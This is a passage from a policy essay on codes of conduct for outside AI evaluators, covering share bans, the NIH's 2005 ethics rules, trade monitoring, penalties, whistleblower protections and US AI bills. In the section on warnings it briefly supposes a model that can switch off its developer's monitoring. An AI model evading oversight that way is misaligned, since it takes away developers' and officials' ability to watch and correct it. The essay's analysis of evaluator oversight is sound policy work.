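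Exempting diversified funds would only slightly weaken protection against trades on news about a single company. Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, accounts for about 8% of the S&P 500, according to 凤凰网. If news that an evaluator learned early raised Nvidia's price by 5%, her $200,000 in an S&P 500 index fund would gain $800 from it, while the same sum in Nvidia stock would gain $10,000. The exemption would weaken protection more for news about the whole industry, because a 5% rise in all 41 of the industry's companies in the index would add nearly $4,900 to her fund.

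### The NIH rules of 2005

The closest natural experiment took place at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. After press reports and congressional hearings about employees' ties to drug companies, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued strict ethics rules in February 2005. The rules banned consulting for industry and barred about 6,000 top employees from owning drug or biotechnology shares, according to California Healthline's *Opposition Among NIH Scientists to New Agency Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines Continues*. Under HHS's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements* (2005), the share ban also covered spouses and minor children, and other employees could hold no more than $15,000 of such investments. Diversified funds were exempt, and spouses who worked in industry could keep shares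 they had received as pay.

Within two months James Battey, who directed the NIH's institute on deafness, announced he would leave. He managed a family trust that paid for the education of his father's seven grandchildren, and had learned he would have to sell some of its assets (California Healthline's *Senior NIH Official Resigns, Citing New Conflict-Of-Interest Policy*). The NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, told a Senate hearing that the philosophy behind the rules would suit a regulator better than a scientific agency (KFF Health News' *NIH Director Zerhouni Says He Will Seek Changes in New Conflict-of-Interest Rules*). In May Battey decided to stay after Zerhouni assured him he could meet his responsibilities to his family (Los Angeles Times, 2005).

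The final rules, issued in August, required only about 200 senior employees and their families to sell shares, and only if their holdings in a company were above $15,000, according to MDedge. About 6,000 people had to disclose their holdings instead. The ban on consulting for industry remained (NIH, 2005).

HHS received more than 1,400 comments, most of them from NIH employees. It refused to drop the share ban entirely, noting that the FDA had applied a similar one since 1972 and that Federal Aviation Administration employees may not own shares in airlines, aircraft makers or their parts suppliers. A specific list like the FAA's would be much easier for AI evaluators to follow than a ban on everything connected to AI. HHS did abandon a requirement to get approval for every outside job, after employees asked why they needed permission to teach piano or paint houses.

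In the summer of 2006 the agency surveyed its staff, and 8,000 people (48%) replied. NIH (2006) reported that 56% expected the rules to hurt recruitment and 55% expected them to hurt retention. Only 7.2% had sold an investment because of the rules. About 12% had looked for a job elsewhere, or considered it, because of them. Among tenured and tenure-track scientists, 39% had done so, and 91% expected the rules to hurt recruitment. Yet 86% of the scientists in this group intended to be working at the agency a year later.

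In NIH's *Memorandum on Ethics Survey Results*, Zerhouni told staff that personnel data for 2005 showed no change in scientists' rates of resignation or retirement. This is weak evidence that divestment didn't drive scientists away, because they had until 30 January 2006 to sell shares under the final rules. The data also can't show what the original rules would have done, because narrowing them in August may have kept people who would otherwise have left, as it seems to have done with Battey.

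The survey covered current employees, so it missed people who had already left or never applied, and only 36% of tenure-track scientists replied. It also measured a whole package of rules. When asked which part would do the agency most harm, 38% chose the limits on outside activities and 27% the limits on financial holdings. NIH planned to survey former senior staff and prospective applicants as well, but in 2014 Peña and colleagues found only two surveys on the subject, both of current NIH staff, and described most other evidence as anecdotal. In the second survey, conducted after the rules had been in force for several years, 80% called them too restrictive, though the scientists were publishing about as many papers as before.

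The NIH evidence suggests that experts will complain loudly about a broad ban on owning shares, and that most will probably stay in their jobs under a narrow one. AI evaluators might be quicker to leave, because a lab could triple their pay and few of them have anything like tenure.

### Who would still apply

A costly rule affects who applies as well as how many people apply. The expected loss of $117,000 a year in the earlier example applies only to candidates who could get a lab job and might want one. People who would never join a lab lose nothing, and neither do people no lab would hire. The rule therefore favors both committed candidates and those without better offers, and an evaluator can't easily tell them apart.

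Restrictions might usefully deter people who see evaluation mainly as a route into a lab. These people have the most reason to please a future employer and could bring it competitors' secrets. But they may also best understand how labs train models. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that lab employees are well suited to evaluating what models can do. An unpaid wait before joining a lab would also favour people with savings and those most willing to make sacrifices for AI safety, who may share the outlook that critics already attack METR for.

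No study has measured the net result of these effects in AI evaluation. Evaluators could get some evidence with little effort by asking people who turn down their job offers whether a restriction influenced the decision. Surveys of existing staff can't show whether restrictions deter applicants, because everyone who replies has accepted the rules.

Recusal is a small burden for the individual but can leave a small organisation without the expertise to evaluate a developer. Suppose only two people at an evaluator can interpret records of reinforcement learning, and each has a one-in-four chance of a disqualifying tie to any given developer. If the ties are independent, both will have to recuse themselves from one developer in 16 on average. With four developers to evaluate, there is a 23% chance that the organisation can't properly cover at least one of them. With a single specialist, the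 chance is 68%. The 23% figure is probably too low, because colleagues often come from the same lab and know the same people, so their ties tend to overlap. Selling shares can remove one reason for recusal, but not a tie through a spouse's job or a former employer.

### Whether safety staff should hold lab equity

People who work on safety inside the labs face the same choice with much more money at stake, because shares make up a large part of their pay. In one online discussion, a researcher joining Anthropic planned to accept equity for now and reconsider later. A critic objected that someone who assesses Claude shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the assessment suggests that further training or deployment is unsafe. Others added that evidence about AI risk is usually ambiguous, so even an honest person can easily rationalise the profitable answer.

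An Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected their decisions, and that friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a prestigious job influenced them far more. That may be true, but another participant pointed out that people are bad at noticing their own biases. Bias from social ties and career concerns is also no reason to accept bias from equity.

A stronger argument for accepting shares is that they can fund charity. According to the same employee, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one on up to half their equity. Someone with $1 million of shares could donate $500,000 and the company would add $1.5 million, so charities would lose $2 million if that person refused the shares. A donor who pledges the money no longer stands to gain from it personally, but still has a reason to want the company to prosper.

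If only safety staff gave up equity, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more powerful, and some good researchers would switch to that work. Paying safety staff the value of the equity in cash would prevent this and still remove their stake in the share price. Some participants saw a small advantage in letting them keep shares, because an employee who argues for a costly delay is more likely to persuade colleagues if she would lose money too. Outsiders are less likely to be persuaded, because they can't easily tell which decisions are good for the company.

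Most of the arguments for letting lab employees hold equity don't apply to outside evaluators. A lab employee who refuses shares gives up pay, but METR and Apollo don't pay their staff in Anthropic or OpenAI stock. Forbidding evaluators to buy that stock rules out one investment among thousands and doesn't reduce their salaries.

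## Building and enforcing a code of conduct

Forbidding evaluators to buy a developer's shares places little burden on them, but a share ban is only one clause of a code of conduct. The other clauses may be urgent. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors will sign contracts, and a duty of non-use is much easier to include in a new contract than to add later.

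### What a code has to settle

A code should bind the organisation itself and everyone who may see nonpublic capability information, including contractors and board members. It should treat trading accounts held by members of an evaluator's household as her own. Relatives outside her household, such as an adult brother, haven't signed the code, so it can only forbid her to tip them off.

The central clause can say in one sentence that nobody may use information from an evaluation for private benefit, their own or anyone else's, until that information is public. The information should include the evaluator's own unpublished conclusions and test schedule, but not general skill. Private benefit should include trades, bets, paid advice, new products and work for a rival.

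Redacted evidence may stay secret until long after the report appears. An evaluator who isn't sure whether something is still secret could have an outside lawyer ask the developer without revealing what she plans to do.

An officer at the evaluation organisation can decide routine questions, but someone independent needs to settle disputes. Ideally every evaluator would adopt the same code. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that AI companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would also stop evaluators from competing for staff by offering looser rules.

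### Three versions

The light version consists of the duty of non-use, which everyone signs before seeing anything confidential.

The middle version adds four rules:

- Staff may not own shares in a lab that their organisation is assessing or in its close rivals.
- They need the officer's approval (preclearance) before trading any individual technology stock or betting on AI.
- People working on an evaluation may not trade in any listed company that it could affect until the report is published.
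- Anyone who starts job talks with an AI developer leaves the evaluation at once.

The trading freeze should apply only to the people on the project. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), colleagues outside a project don't even know the developer's name. If the officer told the whole staff about a freeze on one developer's suppliers, everyone could guess the name. For the same reason, the officer should check everyone else's trading requests against one long list that rarely changes.

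The strict version also bans individual shares across the AI sector, including those of named chipmakers, cloud providers and other suppliers, but exempts diversified funds. It adds a paid cooling-off period, assumed here to be six months, before anyone may join a developer or start a business that sells to developers.

### Four cases

| Case | Light version | Middle version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
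| Buying a chipmaker's shares | Forbids it only if she uses a secret, which is hard to prove | Stops it until publication; afterwards she needs approval | Forbids it for as long as she works there |
| Betting on a release date | Forbids it if she uses a secret | Requires approval, which the officer would refuse | Same as the middle version |
| Founding a company that sells training environments | Allows it if she uses only her skill | Allows it, but takes her off the evaluation once she seeks backers or customers among developers | Delays it by six months |
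| Joining a rival lab | Allows it if she takes no secrets | Allows it, but takes her off the evaluation once talks begin | Delays it by six months |

The middle version does most to stop the purchase of chip shares, since nobody has to prove what the buyer knew. It could still miss a purchase based on redacted evidence and made after publication, because the freeze would be over and an officer who had never seen the evidence might approve the trade. The project's leader could prevent this by telling the officer which companies the redacted findings still affect, without saying why. The strict version needs no such arrangement, but it would force a biologist who only tests whether models help people make pathogens to sell her chip shares, even though she has learned nothing about them. All the versions would let both of them buy index funds.

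The strict version adds nothing for bets. All three versions would miss a bet placed through a friend or a pseudonymous account. The middle and strict versions would also block some harmless bets, such as an evaluator's $20 bet on a launch by a developer whose models her organisation has never tested, but losing the chance to make such bets hardly matters.

The hardest case is an evaluator who starts a company that sells training environments. The light version forbids her to build products around results from an unreleased model, but nobody will notice if she only uses those results to decide what not to build. The middle version helps only if looking for investors or customers counts as job talks. Otherwise she could plan the company in the evenings and choose which files to read at work to suit her plans. The strict version makes honest and dishonest founders alike wait six months. If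 the unreleased model comes out during that time, a dishonest founder loses most of her advantage.

If an evaluator joins a rival lab, the light version covers both a training recipe and a hint about which method to try first, though the hint would be very hard to detect. The middle version reduces what she can take with her. If she negotiates for six weeks, she doesn't see the developer's records during that time. This works only if the rule covers talks with any developer, because a rule on job talks as narrow as Apollo Research's rule on financial interests would let her read one lab's training data while she negotiated with its rival.

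The strict version's six-month delay would protect launch dates better than it would protect training methods. It would also hold up people leaving for unrelated work. In California, it could only be a request unless the law changed.

### Checking accounts and logs

American investment advisers monitor their employees' trades in a way that evaluators could copy. Under the SEC's Rule 204A-1, staff with access to confidential information about clients' trades must report their own holdings within ten days of getting that access and once a year afterward. They must also report their trades every quarter and get approval before buying shares in an initial public offering or a private placement. The reports generally cover the holdings and trades of relatives who live with them, but not ordinary mutual funds. Evaluators would need the approval requirement for private placements, because shares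 in OpenAI or in a friend's start-up don't appear on an ordinary brokerage statement.

Staff can also sign a quarterly statement that they have listed all their accounts and followed the code. Dishonest staff will sign it anyway, as the Richmond Fed examiner did when he lied on his forms, but the lie is easier to prove than misuse of a secret. It also makes it harder for them to claim that they had told their employer about a trade.

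Random checks make such statements more credible. Suppose an evaluator has 35 employees and each quarter asks seven, chosen at random, for complete brokerage records. Over a year, each employee would have a 59% chance of being checked at least once. The checks would still miss an account that an employee had hidden completely.

Prediction markets need a different method. Sports leagues already tell betting companies which players and staff may not bet. Similarly, an evaluator could give Kalshi a list of its employees. The list should include all employees, since listing only the people on one project would reveal that the project exists. A list would be much less useful for Polymarket's main site, where users trade under pseudonyms.

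Access logs become useful when someone compares them with trades. Nobody made that kind of comparison between Gilman's calls and the committee's meetings. However, the developer shouldn't see evaluators' bank records, and the evaluator may not be allowed to keep the developer's logs, so each could send its records to an outside accounting or compliance firm. The firm would look for matches and report them to the evaluator's board.

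A match between a trade and the opening of a file would not prove misconduct by itself. If 35 people each make ten trades in a year, and 5% of those trades happen to come soon after someone opened a relevant file, the firm will find about 18 innocent matches. It would need to ask each person for an explanation before penalizing anyone.

### Penalties

How large a penalty has to be depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an evaluator can make a profit *G* from a forbidden trade, and with probability *p* she is caught, loses the profit and pays a penalty *F*. The trade is a losing bet for her if

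*F* > *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*

For the $24,000 profit on the optical-parts supplier, the penalty must exceed $216,000 if she has a 10% chance of getting caught. With the random checks above, assuming a check always finds the trade, it only has to exceed about $17,000. Better checks let a code use penalties that an ordinary researcher could pay. The formula ignores prosecution and the damage to her career, which might deter her more than either penalty.

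Contract damages would be hard to use against an evaluator who buys a supplier's shares because of what she learned about an unreleased model. The developer would have to show a loss, and her purchase may have caused none. The contract could name a sum in advance, but California courts will not enforce one that bears no reasonable relationship to the harm the parties expected. A clause requiring her to give up the profit is more promising. The money could go to a charity that neither side controls, so that the developer would gain nothing by accusing her. If she instead took a training recipe to a rival, the developer's loss could be large enough to make an ordinary lawsuit a serious threat.

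Losing access would hurt an evaluator more than almost any fine, but developers could abuse the power to withdraw it. One way to limit abuse is to let the developer suspend a named person for two weeks if it gives its evidence in writing. The evaluator's organisation would send a replacement, the evaluation would continue, and someone other than the developer would decide whether the suspended person could return.

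Under a professional register, developers would give only registered evaluators access to their unreleased models, so a person removed for trading on secrets couldn't move to another evaluation organisation and continue this work. That person could still work for a developer, unless developers also agreed not to hire people removed from the register. The body that runs the register should publish its reasons for each removal, because outsiders would otherwise be unable to tell whether someone was removed for misconduct or in retaliation.

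### Who could police evaluators

The obvious candidate to run a register is the AI Evaluator Forum, which has already written a standard. But its twelve members would be judging themselves and one another. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how closely they are connected. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties do not show that anyone would protect a friend, but it would often be hard to form a panel from the Forum whose members did not know the accused. The Forum could write the code and leave others to judge alleged breaches.

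A developer should be able to complain and supply evidence, but not to choose the judges or pay them directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that AI companies pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company, into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, set eligibility rules, rotate evaluators between companies and keep a protected channel for reporting interference.

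Koivula and Tlaie designed the fund to prevent bias, but it could also enforce a code. It could make the duty of non-use a condition of eligibility, pay for the outside firm that compares logs with trades, and appoint a panel, perhaps of retired judges and auditors, to hear cases. A single developer could then not cut off an evaluator's income by accusing it of cheating. The money would still come from the industry, so an evaluator that annoyed every developer might still lose its funding. Donations or a compulsory levy would reduce that risk.

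The government could also keep the register. It can compel witnesses, which a private panel can't, and it doesn't depend on developers for access. But it has its own interests in what evaluators publish, and an official who disliked a report could pressure an evaluator by threatening its registration, so evaluators would need a right of appeal to a court.

### Leaving room for warnings

A ban on private use should never stop an evaluator from reporting a danger. If she concludes that a model can switch off its developer's monitoring and tells the company's board and the Commerce Department, the code should protect her report even if no law has been broken and even if she made an honest mistake. If she also bet against the company's shares before reporting, the code should penalize her for the bet, even if her warning was accurate.

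The code should count only such things as money, securities, products and jobs as private benefits. If it followed *Dirks* and also counted a better reputation, a developer could accuse almost any evaluator who published a striking result of having used the developer's information to advance her career. Whoever accuses an evaluator should have to prove the accusation.

It should also say whom she may tell. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from ISED, Canada's industry department, distinguishes the model's developer, who may need full details of a flaw to fix it, from trusted bodies such as governments, and from the public. A clause on warnings could follow the same division. She could give officials and the developer's board everything relevant. The AI Evaluator Forum letter already asks for prompt, unfiltered communication with boards. If neither acted within a set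 time, she could tell the public that a serious danger remained, but not how to exploit it.

Federal law already protects some reports. Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede an individual from contacting the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also protects people other than employees. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million for asking clients to sign agreements that kept them from approaching the SEC on their own initiative. Private companies must comply too. Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 over agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

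An outside evaluator working with Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore tell the SEC that the company had misled investors about a model's safety, even if her contract forbade it. She might receive an award of 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects in a large case, although SEC rules exclude some outsiders hired for internal audits or investigations. An award is a private benefit from nonpublic information, so a code that bans private use has to exempt awards, or the ban could break Rule 21F-17.

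The rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible breaches of securities law. A model that could help someone make a weapon may be very dangerous even if no investor has been deceived. The related federal ban on retaliation applies to employers, so it would not clearly stop a developer from ending an outside evaluator's access.

California's SB 53 covers dangers more directly, but it protects a narrower group. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain matters to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, or retaliate against one who does. These matters include a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A METR researcher working inside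 Anthropic does that kind of work, but she is METR's employee, so SB 53 does not appear to protect her from Anthropic. A freelancer whom a developer pays directly might argue that she is its employee under California law.

California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a wider definition that would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The European Union's whistleblower directive also goes further than SB 53 by protecting people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to people who report breaches of the act.

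Outside evaluators in California have some other protection. The state's general whistleblower law forbids METR to punish an employee for reporting a suspected violation of law to the authorities. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The whistleblower exception in the federal trade-secrets act also applies to outside evaluators. But none of these laws would clearly stop a developer from shutting METR out after a report about a danger that broke no law, so for now only the contract can prevent that.

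### The federal bills

No federal bill on frontier AI is known to contain an express duty of non-use for private evaluators. Some provisions in the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) come close. The bill would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations, which would assess the largest developers at least every six months. The department would write rules on conflicts of interest, require organisations to audit their own staff and leaders for independence from the AI industry, and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. The lead assessor would have to certify in each report that the organisation had no conflicts.

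Those provisions deal with bias. For confidentiality, the bill relies largely on the developer, which could impose reasonable requirements narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. An evaluator who told nobody about a launch date but bet on it would not clearly break any of these rules. The department could probably fix this without going back to Congress, since it could also make other rules that licensing reasonably requires. It could adopt the whole middle version that way.

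Enforcement would be clumsy, though. The bill's fines of up to $1 million a day apply to developers, while a verification organisation risks losing its licence. Few organisations can do this work, so the department might hesitate to close one down over an employee's $7,000 bet. Fines for individuals would be more useful.

The bill handles warnings better. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could also review redactions that an official considered too broad. But a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so evaluators would still need a contract clause covering smaller dangers. The bill would make licensed organisations immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes themselves, which are different from a developer's lawsuit for breach of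 confidentiality.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. If those government evaluators were federal employees, the ethics rules that bind CAISI's testers would already forbid them to use what they learn for private gain, but evaluators under the other two bills would need a new rule. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, and private evaluators are already inside the labs.

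States might act sooner. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. Under that approach, California could extend SB 53 to outside evaluators and add a duty of non-use. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress might leave states less room, because it would override some state AI laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours, and labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Such a registration requirement could support a professional register if the department could remove people for misusing information.

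Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Don Beyer says the SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text. Giving evaluators a duty not to use what they learn about unreleased models, with an exception for warnings, would add only a few lines to any of the bills.
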